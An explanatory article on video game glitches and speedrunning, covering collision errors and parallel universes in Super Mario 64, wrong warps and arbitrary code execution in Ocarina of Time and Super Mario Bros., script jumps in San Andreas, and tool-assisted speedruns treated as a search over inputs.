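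An overall maximum has to be high enough for everything the designers want to allow, including explosions and long falls. Half-Life 2's maximum is about ten times the speed of a sprinting jump, so it stops players who hop backward from accelerating forever but still lets them go much faster than a sprinting jump. SourceRuns' *Accelerated Hop* records that the trick even works in Half-Life: Alyx, Valve's 2020 virtual-reality game, when players start it without a headset.

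## Passing through walls and leaving the map

Players call it clipping when a character passes through a surface that should be solid. Mario can clip through a wall if he moves fast enough, because the engine tests for walls only at certain moments. If he travels far enough between two tests, he can be in front of the wall at one and behind it at the next. Players also clip through gaps where two surfaces meet, or get engines to push a character who overlaps a surface out on the wrong side.

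### A level made of triangles

The surfaces of a 3D level usually consist of triangles, and the engine checks each new position of the character against a list of nearby triangles. To keep these lists short, it divides the level into cells. Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference* gives the distance from a level's centre to its edge as 8,192 units and the width of a cell as 1,024 units, so the grid is 16 by 16 cells. According to the CloudModding OoT Wiki, Ocarina of Time typically divides its levels into 10 by 4 by 10 blocks, each with its own lists of floors, walls and ceilings.

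Super Mario 64 sorts its triangles by slope into the same three kinds. Ukikipedia's *Surface* (2023) defines them using an arrow of length one that sticks out of the triangle at a right angle. If the arrow rises by more than 0.01, the triangle is a floor, and if it falls by more than 0.01, the triangle is a ceiling. Otherwise, it is a wall. A wall can therefore lean up to about half a degree from the vertical, or one unit for every hundred units of height.

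The engine treats the three kinds very differently.

- A wall pushes Mario away if he comes within 50 units of it on either side. On the ground, the engine measures this from a point 60 units above his feet. A second test, 30 units above his feet, uses a distance of 24.
- A floor acts from 78 units below its surface to 100 above. If Mario ends a step slightly under a floor, the engine lifts him onto it, which is how he climbs stairs.
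- A ceiling acts from 160 units below its surface, and upwards from there until the next floor. Nintendo probably wanted to keep Mario out of the inside of solid objects.

A place with no floor anywhere beneath it is out of bounds. Mario can't walk or jump there, because the engine cancels any step that would take him out of bounds. If something else forces him there, he dies. Levels that he can fall off have a floor far below that kills him as he nears it, so the air around them is still in bounds.

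### Stepping over a wall

The engine looks only at the point where each of Mario's four quarter steps ends. Suppose he is touching a wall, so that its push holds him 50 units in front of it. A head-on quarter step of d units takes him to d − 50 units behind the surface. The wall still acts on him there if that distance is 50 or less, so he clears it only if

d > 100.

Mario moves a quarter of his speed in each quarter step, so he needs a speed above 400 units per frame to cross the wall's 100-unit reach in one step. If he approaches at an angle θ away from head-on, he needs 400 / cos θ, which is 800 at 60 degrees. The fastest forward long jump moves him only 12 units per quarter step, so the engine tests the wall about eight times before he can cross that distance. With one-frame backwards long jumps from a standing start at speed 16, he passes 400 on the ninth jump.

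Even after getting past a wall, Mario can only move to a spot with a floor below it. Many walls have no floor behind them, so the engine cancels the step and he stays where he was. In mid-air, the engine treats the missing floor as a wall. Ukikipedia notes that the game then plays a different sound from the usual bump, so players can hear whether a wall or a missing floor stopped them.

To keep Mario out of a solid block, the game makes each face push him towards that face's front. If the block is no more than 100 units thick, a step that takes him just beyond the near face's reach puts him within reach of the far face, which pushes him out on the other side.

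Doom stores positions in a format with a limited range, so its collision test can fail on very long walls. Doom Wiki's *Long wall error* (2008) reports that things can pass straight through walls more than about 10,000 units long.

Programmers know how to prevent stepping over. Celeste's engine does it by moving one pixel at a time. The usual method in 3D is a swept test, which finds the first surface the character's box would touch along its path. A student game engine from UCSD's CSE 125 course includes swept tests and "seam welding", which handles the joins between neighbouring triangles. Both take more computation than checking four points, a difference that mattered on a 1996 console.

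### Parallel universes

The same method has a much stranger result in Super Mario 64. The engine stores Mario's position as floating-point numbers, which can be enormous, but it cuts each coordinate down to a 16-bit integer before looking for the floor below him or the ceiling above him. This mismatch also causes overflow jumps. If a coordinate is beyond about 32,000 in either direction, the engine in effect adds or subtracts 65,536 until the number fits. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* gives the example of a coordinate of 40,000, for which the engine looks up the floor at −25,536.

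If Mario's coordinate is 65,636, the engine looks up the floor at 100, so he can stand on nothing visible as if he were at 100 in the real level. The level's floors and ceilings repeat every 65,536 units in every direction, and players call the copies parallel universes. The engine uses the full coordinates for walls and for objects such as enemies, so the copies contain neither unless a player brings an object along. Ukikipedia is right to include ceilings in the copies, because the notes in Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.c File Reference* mark the same conversion in the ceiling search as in the floor search. The pannenkoek2012 Wikia, a fan site, says the copies have no ceilings.

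A level is at most 16,384 units across, which leaves at least 49,152 units with no floor between one copy and the next. Mario can't cross this gap gradually, since the engine would cancel any step that ended in it. He has to jump it in a single quarter step, so his speed must be about

4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units per frame.

A speed of 262,144 is more than 5,000 times the cap on a forward long jump. A speed of 100,000 would not work, because each quarter step would cover 25,000 units and end in the gap between copies of the map. With one-frame backwards long jumps, Mario passes 262,144 on the 25th jump, which takes under two seconds at 15 jumps a second.

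If all four of Mario's quarter steps end over a floor, he finishes the frame four copies of the map away. If the second, third or fourth would end out of bounds, the engine stops him one, two or three copies away, and players call him misaligned.

The speed needn't be exactly 262,144. At 262,544, each quarter step is 65,636 units long, which moves Mario one copy over and 100 units further along the level. After four quarter steps, he is four copies away and 400 units further along. If he then returns at exactly 262,144, he ends up in the real level, 400 units from where he started, without having touched any wall in between. Ukikipedia compares planning such a route to moving in five dimensions, three for Mario's position in the level and two for which copy he is in.

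Copies above and below the level work differently because the engine uses Mario's truncated height to find a surface and his full height to determine how that surface affects him. High above the level, the engine finds the real level's ceiling far below Mario, so the whole space acts like solid ceiling. Far below the level, it finds a real floor above him and lifts him onto it.

Precision gets worse with distance. Beyond about 16.8 million units, or 256 copies, neighbouring positions are at least two units apart. Far enough out, Mario can't move from one to the next.

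### Crashes that emulators leave out

On the Nintendo 64, converting a number beyond about 2.1 billion to an integer crashes the game. Mario's position would cause this only if he were over 32,000 copies away. But when he walks, the engine multiplies his speed by 16,384 to work out how far his body should tilt, and the result is large enough to crash the game at speeds above about 131,000, half the speed he needs to reach a copy. The game also tends to crash if the camera enters a copy, if Mario bumps into something there, or if he hits a wall head-on at such speeds.

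Nintendo's re-releases for the Wii and Wii U don't crash, and neither do most emulators, programs that imitate the console on a computer. A route that works in an emulator may therefore fail on the console, so players normally check their tool-assisted runs of the game on a real one, according to TASVideos. Players also modified one emulator to crash where the console does.

### Finishing levels without jumping

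Parallel universes became famous through players who try to finish levels while pressing A, the jump button, as few times as possible. The best known is Scott Buchanan, who posts videos as pannenkoek2012. Cliffipedia describes how he collected one star without pressing A by using glitches to clone many walking enemies and stack them into a ladder. He planned it for two years.

In January 2016 he published *Watch for Rolling Rocks - 0.5x A Presses*, about a star in a level called Hazy Maze Cave. The half refers to a press that the player only needs to hold, so it can begin before entering the level. Each backwards long jump requires an A press, so Mario has to build up speed by walking instead, which takes about twelve hours. He then uses the copies to reach places that he would normally have to jump to.

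The copies suit this challenge because Mario can use them to reach a place without passing through what lies in between. According to Ukikipedia, he can reach a copy in 11 of the game's 15 main levels, and in four he can do so without pressing A. In most of the others, players have not found a place where he can gain enough speed.

The challenge also makes players look for different errors than speedrunners do, because a method that takes twelve hours is useless in a speedrun. Some of what players know about this engine comes from people who aren't trying to finish quickly.

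### The invisible walls

Many players of Super Mario 64 have hit an invisible wall in mid-air. In April 2024 Buchanan published a video about these walls that runs for three and three-quarter hours. *This is invisible walls explained, once and for all* (2024), a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes him as saying he worked on it "day and night" for ten months. Viewers summarised his findings in a discussion on the site Tildes, *Super Mario 64's invisible walls explained once and for all*.

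Some of the walls, such as those at the edge of a level, are deliberate. Most of the others result from the rules for floors and ceilings. The engine rejects any position that has no floor beneath it or is within reach of a ceiling, so a tiny error in a level's shape can block a whole column of air.

One kind of error is a hole in the floor. The engine looks up floors at whole-number coordinates, and the rounded corners of neighbouring triangles don't always meet. If there is no lower floor beneath the hole, Mario can't enter the air above it. Moving platforms often have such holes because the engine rounds their corners as they move.

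The other kind involves ceilings, which extend upwards until they meet a floor. The underside of a ledge is a ceiling, and it should end at the floor on top of the ledge. But if the side of the ledge leans by less than half a degree, the game treats it as a wall, which doesn't stop the ceiling. This leaves a thin strip with no floor above it, where the ceiling extends upwards without limit. Macil, a commenter on Tildes, says each level has about half a dozen places like this. In the American version of one level, Rainbow Ride, the builders left the top off a chimney, so its ceiling also extends upwards without limit and can trap Mario permanently.

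Most of these walls are only one unit thick, so Mario often passes through them without the player noticing. At a speed of 32, a quarter step covers 8 units, so one of his steps lands on a one-unit strip about one time in eight, which is also the fraction Macil gives. The chance rises as Mario slows down. As a child, Macil sometimes wondered, after a slow backflip over some spot failed, whether a faster, more direct jump would get through, but he dismissed the idea as superstition. He also blamed himself for some falls, and once decided that a platform must be off-limits.

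So children met these errors in ordinary play, perhaps very often, and the errors still went unexplained because each looked like a player's mistake. The discussion gives no count of the people who had already worked out the cause. The notes in the decompiled source describe it under the name "exposed ceilings". But those few lines don't give the locations of the walls, which depend on the triangles of each level, so somebody had to search the levels for them.

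The same source notes list other faults in the search for surfaces. At some points along the seam between two walls, the engine finds neither wall, which the notes call "quantum tunneling". The search returns at most four walls, so it can miss a fifth. It also returns the first suitable floor on its list, which is not always the highest, so one floor can make a hole in another.

The video soon led to another discovery, this time about a door at the bottom of the slide in the level Cool, Cool Mountain. Mario can leave through the door but not return. HotHardware's *Super Mario 64's Secret Door Is Finally Opened After 28 Years* explains that players already knew the door worked from outside. Mario has to be walking and close to the door to open it, but the wall pushes him away. If he clips through the wall, he falls to his death because there is no floor behind it. According to Tom's Hardware's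 *28 years later, unopenable door in Super Mario 64's Cool, Cool Mountain*, a speedrunner called Alexpalix saw the video and worked out how to open the door without modifying the game.

Also in 2024, a player called Sjmhrp moved a large log through a cliff in Tall, Tall Mountain. The log normally rolls a short way from side to side. The engine stores its speed more finely than its position, so rounding can leave it slightly displaced after it rolls out and back. GamesRadar+'s *Behold, a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34-frame loop* describes how repeating a 34-frame movement 2.8 million times, over 36 days, takes the log through the cliff. Nobody knows a use for this. An ordinary tester would never see it, since each repetition changes almost nothing.

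### Pushed out on the wrong side

In Super Mario Bros. (1985), a two-dimensional game, Mario can enter walls at walking speed because of how the engine corrects overlaps. The levels consist of blocks 16 pixels wide and high. If Mario gets partly into a wall, the engine pushes him out over several frames while still checking whether there is a solid block under his feet.

In Super Mario Bros., players can make Mario jump again in mid-air by using a wall, a trick called the wall jump. If his feet are level with the top of one of the wall's blocks and he is at least one pixel inside the wall, the game treats that block as floor. TASVideos adds that he must also be moving towards the wall at more than one pixel per frame. Retrovolve's *You Can Wall Jump in Super Mario Bros. for NES* describes the wall as having a seam every 16 pixels. The trick also works in Super Mario Bros. 3, but the timing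 is harder because the engine pushes Mario out of the wall faster.

When Mario enters a wall in mid-air, the engine pushes him opposite to the direction the player is steering, presumably because the programmers assumed that a player who enters a wall is steering into it. In a wall clip, the player steers away as soon as the push begins, so the engine pushes Mario into the wall.

Once Mario stands inside the wall, the engine pushes him left if any of his upper body sticks out past the wall's left edge, and right otherwise. So a player going right has to get Mario's upper body completely past that edge. TASVideos gives the steps for small Mario at a wall with a solid ceiling above it.

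1. Do a wall jump at the block just below the ceiling.
2. Jump again at once on landing, and steer left, away from the wall, during the jump.
3. Repeat this, usually three or four times. Each jump takes Mario deeper.
4. Walk right. The engine now pushes him right as well, and he goes through the wall.

Big Mario only has to crouch, jump into the corner and start walking, because his head is already well inside the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the trick is the hardest on TASVideos' list. Mario must be at least three pixels deep on the first frame, which depends on his position to a sixteenth of a pixel. The screen doesn't show this fraction, and players adjust it by pressing left for single frames while running right.

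The game also has a 2D version of stepping over a wall between frames. Its firebars, which are rotating chains of fireballs, move so far from one frame to the next that one can pass Mario without touching him on any frame.

A push in the wrong direction probably also explains a trick in The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim, a 2011 role-playing game. The player holds a plate flat against a wall, runs into it, and can come out on the other side. Bethesda, the game's developer, hasn't published the engine's code, so outsiders can't trace the cause as exactly as in Super Mario 64. Most likely, the engine has to keep the player clear of both the plate and the wall, and in moving the player away from the plate it moves them through the wall.

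A clip can also take the player to part of a level before the game has set it up. In World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., Mario can pass through the wall near the end and reach the pipes behind it early. The game stores only one destination for all the pipes on the screen and updates it as the screen scrolls. If Mario enters the first pipe before the update, the game sends him to an unintended level that players call the Minus World. In the cartridge version, this is a copy of the underwater World 2-2 that repeats forever. The disk version that Nintendo sold in Japan has different data in the same place, so the pipe leads to three odd levels that players can finish.

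## From game errors to control of the running program

Mario reaches the Minus World more because of an out-of-date number in memory than because of how he moves. A running game stores everything as numbers in memory, including where Mario stands and which enemies are near him. Some consoles keep the program's instructions in the same memory. Players have learned to change these numbers by playing, and in several games they can now make the console run instructions they enter with the controller.

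### Warping to the wrong place

The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time (1998) shows how far this can go in one game. Reid (2026), in *Using Glitches for… Speedrunning?*, traces its speedruns to 2003, when the record was 6 hours 45 minutes. In 2005 a player cut it to 5 hours 4 minutes with the help of a glitch. Players also found clips, and TASVideos describes an old one that is still useful. If Link jumps and slashes on the right frame below a certain bridge, the engine lifts him onto it because he is close enough to its floor.

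A clip like that moves Link a few steps, but a wrong warp, in which an exit leads somewhere its designers did not intend, can take him from the first dungeon to the end of the game. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp Explained* traces wrong warps to the game's table of 1,556 entrance records, each of which names an area and a position in it. Every entrance has at least four records, one for each combination of day or night and child or adult Link. If a cutscene should play when Link arrives, the game skips these four records and then moves further down the table by the cutscene's number.

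1. Link beats the boss of the first dungeon and steps into a blue light that carries him out. The game stores the entrance he should go to and the number of the cutscene to play there, which is 1.
2. Using another glitch, the player keeps control of Link and opens the door back into the dungeon on exactly the right frame. The door replaces the stored entrance with its own, record 594, and leaves the cutscene number alone.
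3. The game calculates 594 + 4 + 1 = 599.
4. Record 599 belongs to another entrance, inside the collapsing tower near the end of the game.

Both stored numbers are valid, but they belong to different exits. Zelda Dungeon's *Zelda Runners Sequence Break* points out that with this trick, Link wins with the help of sages he never rescued. The first record to use it, in 2012, took 34 minutes 59 seconds, almost 12 minutes less than the previous record.

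Wrong warps often crash the game. The tower has no cutscene, so the game tries to play whatever data is at the address of the last cutscene played. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp*, the game never clears that address when a cutscene ends, so runners have to plan which cutscene they watch last.

### Writing to memory that something else now uses

A stale reference is an address that is still stored after the object it pointed to is gone, and Ocarina of Time has a more useful one. When Link picks up a rock, the game stores the rock's address in memory and, on every frame, writes the position of his hands there so that the rock moves with him. Normally the game doesn't unload a rock that Link is carrying, but a camera trick lets him pick one up without this protection. If he then walks into another area, the game unloads the rock but keeps its address. Something else loads into the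 same space, and the game continues to write Link's position or angle into it, an error programmers call use after free.

In October 2019 a player called Glitches0and0stuff noticed that a boomerang carrying an object between rooms came back with a door. According to TASVideos, players had seen something similar in 2007 but lacked the tools to inspect the game's memory. This time they took about two weeks to change a treasure chest's contents and two more to run their own instructions.

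ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* sorts the uses of the glitch by what the player overwrites. Overwriting an object's data can change a chest's contents. Overwriting the address of a piece of code makes the game run a different piece, but only one that its programmers wrote. Overwriting the code itself, or getting the game to run data as code, is called arbitrary code execution and lets the player do almost anything. According to the runner dannyb in Digital Trends' *How Zelda*, arbitrary code execution in any game requires players to control some region of memory well enough to make its contents look like code, and to be able to send the processor there.

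The makers of a tool-assisted run that finishes in 6 minutes 37 seconds did it this way.

1. Link collects certain rupees, the game's money, and crosses between two areas several times in a fixed pattern, so that objects load into known places in memory.
2. He picks up a rock while the camera is too far away for the game to update it, then walks into the next area. The game unloads the rock.
3. When Link returns, the code of an invisible object, which rewards him for jumping between platforms, lies where the rock was. He lets go of the rock, and the game writes the angle he is facing over part of an instruction. Only 44 of the 65,536 possible angles work.
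4. The altered instruction sends the processor to Link's own data. Two other angles there, the way he last moved and the way he last aimed, together form an instruction to jump to the stored controller inputs.
5. For six frames, the buttons and sticks of two controllers serve as instructions. They point the game at the cutscene with the closing credits and start it.

People playing by hand can't press that many buttons so precisely. In the version Reid describes, they prepare the data by typing a particular name for their character at the start. Link's stale reference alters the code that the game runs when it unloads a fairy, which then makes two changes in memory that depend on the two halves of the name. One changes where a patch of grass leads, and the other sets the cutscene number to 7. When Link leaves the area, he warps to the credits, so the run still ends with a wrong warp.

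The record for finishing *Ocarina of Time* stood at about 17 minutes until late 2019 (Crombie, *Ocarina of Time Beaten in Under 10 Minutes*, 2020). MrCheeze showed the credits warp with tools on 3 January 2020 and repeated it on a real console on 15 January (Phenixx Gaming, *Ocarina of Time World Speedrun Records Get Smashed*, 2020). By early February, Lozoots had finished in 9 minutes 56 seconds (video in Nintendo Life, *Speedrunner Beats Zelda Ocarina of Time in Under 10 Minutes*, 2020). Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda* lists a run of 3 minutes 50.95 seconds by Murph_E on 11 May 2023, and Reid gave the record as 3 minutes 47 seconds in February 2026.

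Few players wanted code execution allowed in every category. Any% is the only category on the game's main leaderboards that allows it, dannyb told Digital Trends.

### A jump in the script of San Andreas

Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas runs its missions from scripts, which are long lists of numbers. Some of the numbers are instructions, and others are values the instructions use. The game keeps a pointer to its current place in each script, according to GTABase's *Beating GTA San Andreas in 15 Minutes Speedrun Guide*, and the glitch moves this pointer to a place the player chooses.

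A player called Powdinet found the first way to do this in 2019, in the version sold through the Windows Store. *Grand Theft Auto* (2019), a page by Decicus, preserves the explanation. One instruction in a script copies the current time into variable number 80. If the player starts a side mission called Vigilante at a particular moment in another mission, the game begins reading this instruction three bytes late, so it skips the "copy" part and treats the variable's number, 80, as the instruction. In the game's scripting language, instruction 80 means "jump to another part of the script", and the game uses the stored time as the destination. The player can therefore choose the start of the last mission as the destination by cancelling an earlier Vigilante mission within a 23-millisecond window about 82 seconds into the game. Powdinet finished in 25 minutes 52 seconds, when the record was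 3 hours 52 minutes, according to PC Gamer's *New GTA*.

In 2025, players found a different setup for the 2021 remaster. Notebookcheck reports that in the original PC version, runs with a script jump had depended on an outside program to limit the frame rate and had their own category. In the last week of January 2026, players found a way to do the jump in that version without an outside program. GamesRadar+'s *After 21 years GTA San Andreas speedrunners discover a wild 31-step skip* summarises a walkthrough by the Reddit user Vitosi4ek.

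The player wins $10,000 by betting on horses, then uses a glitch to start a second copy of the main script. Stunt jumps then take money away instead of awarding it, so the player can go into debt, which breaks the limits on casino bets. At a casino table, the player places three bets of exact amounts, which the game stores as numbers that also encode two script instructions. One waits fifteen seconds and the other jumps to the start of the last mission. Much later, after drowning a motorbike in a lake eight times and getting two missions to run at once, the player fails one of the missions and the game reads the bets as part of its script.

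A runner called creezyful used this to finish in 53 minutes 46 seconds. The previous record for the original PC version was nearly three hours. The player writes instructions for the game's own scripting language, which is enough to choose what happens next, but unlike in Ocarina of Time, doesn't gain control of the processor.

### A crash in The Lost Levels

Nintendo's Japanese sequel to Super Mario Bros., known elsewhere as The Lost Levels, came out in 1986 and uses nearly the same engine as the original. In March 2025 a player called LuigiSidekick was playing it casually when it crashed in the final castle, World 8-4. Others traced the crash to an object overflow, in which a game loads more objects than it has room for and writes the extra one over whatever comes next in memory. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) explains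 how it works.

1. The game marks each of its object slots with a number, and zero means that the slot is free. A long firebar needs two slots. If only one is free, the routine that places the second half keeps searching past the end of the list, because nothing tells it to stop there.
2. The next zero after the list is a byte that the game never uses, so the first overflow does no harm.
3. If this happens again, the routine finds a zero further on, among the numbers that record each enemy's type. Zero there means a green Koopa, a kind of turtle. The routine overwrites it with 132.
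4. The game looks up the code for enemy type 132 in a table that is much too short. It reads past the end of the table and takes unrelated data as an address. That address happens to be three bytes before the place where the game stores the controller buttons.
5. The processor runs whatever it finds there as instructions.

The player controls what it finds by holding buttons on both controllers that together form a jump instruction. The positions of two fireballs set the jump's destination, and the player throws them so that the jump leads to the code that ends the game when Mario touches the axe behind Bowser. The team submitted a complete run on 1 April 2025, four days after one of its members first saw the post about the crash. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026) improved that run by nine frames and is 19.25 seconds faster than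 the best tool-assisted run without code execution.

### Super Mario Bros. after forty years

Super Mario Bros. contains the same faulty routine. In 2025 alexyweb and colleagues wrote that none of its levels would let a player create a false enemy type, and that the cartridge version would probably crash anyway. threecreepio began studying the game that spring, expecting to confirm that code execution was impossible, and repeatedly gave up and returned to it until October. By April 2026 the team had a working method. The claim about enemy types may still be correct, because the new method overwrites the player character's state instead.

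It works only on the Famicom Disk System version, where the first level of the Minus World reads part of the game's program code as its list of enemies. By chance, this produces many Bowsers, which need two slots each. The level had no Koopa in the right place and nothing to fill the last free slot at the right moment. One Goomba would have worked if it had walked to the right. threecreepio then remembered that Goombas become Buzzy Beetles once the player has finished the game, and a Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands.

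1. The player enters the Minus World and finishes its three levels. This counts as finishing the game, so Goombas now become Buzzy Beetles.
2. Playing as Luigi, the player returns to the first Minus World level and goes past its flagpole. By standing on the right side of the screen, Luigi makes a Buzzy Beetle walk right, and it fills a slot that a Bowser needs.
3. A Bowser overflows the list and fills two unused bytes. When another overflows it, Luigi is standing on the ground, so the next zero in memory is the number for his state. The game overwrites it with 132.
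4. Luigi's state is normally between 0 and 3 and selects the code that moves him. With 132, the game reads past the end of the table and sends the processor to an address that belongs to the graphics chip.
5. The processor reads an instruction from the chip while the chip is deciding what to draw. The value it gets is the height of a squid called a Blooper. At the right height, the value forms an instruction that writes the number 8 into the game's program. Because the player chose Luigi, the write lands one byte further along than it would for Mario, in the routine that moves mushrooms.
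6. The player resets the console. The altered program stays in memory.
7. In World 3-1 the player hits a block and waits for the mushroom to rise. The altered routine leaves an extra byte on the stack, where the processor keeps the addresses it has to return to. The processor therefore returns to the wrong place, 22 bytes before the stored controller buttons.
8. The player has arranged those 22 bytes so that they do no damage as instructions. (In World 1-1 the number for the background scenery would freeze the processor.) Over the next twelve frames, the buttons form twelve instructions, which set the world number to 8 and start the ending.

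HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* puts the shortest known route at 5 minutes 15 seconds and its gap to the record at about 30 seconds. The record is a little under 4 minutes 55 seconds, so the gap is nearer 20 seconds. In Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026), Kosmic, a leading runner of the game who joined the project, says the point was "more so about the achievement of making it possible". Players can also use the glitch to visit any level.

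The route can't work on the cartridge, which holds the program in a chip that the console can only read. The disk version copies the program into ordinary memory, where step 5 can change it. The cartridge's Minus World also lacks the Bowsers. Players had already run their own code in the cartridge version, but only by swapping cartridges mid-game. TASVideos describes the simplest known swap, in which the number of steps a player takes in Nintendo's Tennis becomes the number of the world where Super Mario Bros. starts. Speedrun rules normally forbid swapping.

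Even with the disk version, the glitch doesn't work every time. The processor and the graphics chip keep separate clocks, which line up in one of four ways when the console starts. In one of these alignments, the processor reads a different value in step 5. Consoles with an older graphics chip can't return a value there. The team got the run to work on a real console at least three times. It also failed many times, and they couldn't always tell whether the cause was the emulator, the console or bad luck.

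### Errors in the physics and errors in the program

Quake players gain speed in the air because the rule for acceleration limits the wrong quantity. Anyone who copied that rule exactly into a new program would copy the error too. The object overflow in Super Mario Bros., the rock's stale address in Ocarina of Time and the misread script in San Andreas are instead faults in the program that runs the physics, so a perfect description of the physical rules would contain none of them. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the rules for how Mario runs, jumps and falls don't involve a list of enemy slots, and a programmer could make the search of that list stop at its end without changing any jump.

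Some glitches, such as the parallel universes of Super Mario 64, are harder to classify. They come from the way the program stores numbers, but players can also treat the repeating floor as a rule of that world. A person who studied only the rules of movement could find Quake's error but not the one in Super Mario Bros. Reading the whole program would not have been enough to find that one either, because step 5 depends on the timing of the graphics chip.

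## Tool-assisted speedruns as a search over inputs

Players must press particular buttons on twelve consecutive frames to run their own code in Super Mario Bros. They work out such sequences by making tool-assisted speedruns, or TASes. The software they use lets them stop the game between frames and try again. TASes began with Doom in the late 1990s, when a programmer released a modified version that could record play in slow motion and over several sittings. In 2003 a video of someone finishing Super Mario Bros. 3 in 11 minutes spread online. Few viewers knew such tools existed, and many considered the run cheating. The video inspired the website that became TASVideos.

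### The problem and its size

In a deterministic game, a TAS answers a precise question. Write s_t for the complete state of the game on frame t, u_t for the buttons held on that frame, and f for the game's program, so that

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).

Let G be the set of states in which the player has finished the game. The speedrunner wants the smallest n for which some list of inputs u_0, …, u_{n−1} leads from the power-on state s_0 to a state s_n in G. *Automated Game Design Learning* (2017) puts the problem more generally, as minimising any chosen quantity, such as the number of button presses. That covers Buchanan's challenge of finishing Super Mario 64 levels with as few A presses as possible.

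A controller for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) has eight buttons, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations on each frame. One second of play at sixty frames a second allows

256⁶⁰ = 2⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ lists of inputs.

The search described in *eien86, WarHippy & Twisted_Eye's NES Pac-Man Championship Edition "maximum score, Normal"* (eien86, 2026), one of the largest on TASVideos, made about nine trillion attempts in thirty days on a 192-core processor. That is enough to try every combination of inputs for five frames, a twelfth of a second, but not for six.

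A program can avoid repeated work by searching states instead of lists of inputs, because many lists lead to the same state. It keeps every state the game can be in on one frame, works out all the states that can follow, discards duplicates and repeats until it reaches a state in G. The first run it finds is the shortest possible. For most games, though, there are soon too many states to fit in any computer's memory.

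The inputs can also include more than button presses. The code execution run of Super Mario Bros. needs a console reset. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) mention in *We Call This Controller Skip* that Resident Evil 7 speedrunners open the graphics menu several times in a run to change the frame rate limit.

### How authors cut it down

Authors usually build a run a few frames at a time. With frame advance, the emulator stops after each frame and waits for the next input. A save state stores the machine's entire state, so the author can try a jump, go back to just before it and try again one frame earlier. Each such retry is called a re-record. The author can also read values in the game's memory that the screen doesn't show, such as fractions of a pixel, to see which of two similar jumps is better.

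Authors also split the game into segments. *MrWint's NES Super Mario Bros. "warpless" in 18:37.46* (MrWint, 2018) explains why this works unusually well for Super Mario Bros. The game stores a timer in one byte, which can count only 255 frames, a little over four seconds. For longer waits, including the one between levels, the programmers used timers that tick once every 21 frames. A player who finishes a level a few frames earlier usually waits for the same tick, so in most cases players can save time only in steps of 21 frames. In the last level, every frame saved shortens the run, because the run ends before the wait.

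Within a segment, a program can sometimes try every possible sequence of inputs. MrWint wrote a simplified model of Mario's movement that ignores enemies, then had a program search all its possible movements for the quickest way to do something precise, such as clipping into a wall. Each state took about ten bytes, and a home computer could hold about a billion of them. To stay within that limit, the program used estimates to skip states that looked useless.

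MrWint's run saved 45 frames on the previous one. A better choice of power-ups gained one step of 21 frames, and a wall clip in World 4-4, tuned to a fraction of a pixel, gained another. The last three frames came from avoiding lag, which is when the game fails to finish its work within a frame. In most other places, the program's best movement matched the one players had found by hand or was only slightly faster. MrWint found nothing to save in the any% run, but pointed out that someone could still discover a new trick. A submission to TASVideos for another category makes a stronger claim, that almost every TAS of Super Mario Bros. on the site had reached its theoretical limit.

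Authors can also control random events. In Super Mario Bros., these depend only on how many frames have passed, so waiting a frame can change them. In the NES version of Arkanoid, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, the random numbers depend on the paddle's position and the hundreds digit of the score. An author changes one of these and checks the result, repeating until the desired event occurs. This can be slow. One author needed about 10,000 re-records to get a critical hit in Dragon Warrior IV, which has a 1 in 256 chance.

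Authors can't always optimise segments separately, because earlier play can affect the random numbers a game produces later. In the Arkanoid run that replaced a 2007 one on TASVideos, the author took seven more frames than necessary on level 16 and five more on level 29. The slower solutions destroyed a different number of enemies, which changed the score and led to better random numbers later. Where players can choose the order of their goals, they also have to find the best route, which *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) treats as a separate optimisation problem.

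### Counting the attempts

Emulators count re-records, so the totals on TASVideos are a rough measure of effort. The table compares the Pac-Man search with three other runs from 2026. The Prince of Persia run comes from *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (2026), the Sonic Mania run from *styng's PC Sonic Mania "Encore Mode" in 27:23.417* (2026), and the Super Mario Bros. run, which collects every item, from a player's upload to TASVideos.

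| Run | Frames | Re-records | Re-records per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic Mania | 98,605 | 26,499 | 0.27 |
| Super Mario Bros., all items | 72,250 | 30,155 | 0.42 |
| Prince of Persia | 26,166 | 62,095 | 2.4 |
| Pac-Man Championship Edition | 18,659 | 9,007,912,619,000 | about 480 million |

The first three authors averaged fewer than three re-records per frame. They could finish because they knew which few of the possible inputs were worth trying. The figures are approximate. Some authors start new files and copy inputs between them, which makes the count too low, and the site often lists the count as "unknown" when a program did the work. The official entry for the Pac-Man run lists 618, and eien86's own text mistakenly gives the full figure as nine quadrillion instead of nine trillion.

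Cook and colleagues write that people make tool-assisted speedruns by hand, without AI search, which is true of most runs but not this one. The aim was the highest score in five minutes. The program, JaffarPlus, at first greedily maximised points and lost to every entry in a competition that eien86 had organised. Two of the entrants, WarHippy and Twisted_Eye, had used different strategies. Twisted_Eye ate pellets early, which scores little at first but speeds up the game and brings more valuable fruit. When eien86 added extra rewards for pellets and fruit, the program's month-long search passed 750,000 points. WarHippy then corrected mistakes in its route and reworked much of it, raising the score to 772,900.

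### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, so researchers analyse generalised games whose levels can be any size. *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (2012) proves that deciding whether Mario can reach the goal in generalised Super Mario Bros. is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe NP-hard problems have no fast general method. For several generalised Zelda games, the same question is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though the time needed may be enormous.

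The 2012 paper also shows that if the levels in Super Mario Bros. grow but the screen stays the same size, the number of states grows only polynomially, so a program can visit them all. Visiting them in order of how soon they can be reached would also give the fastest run.

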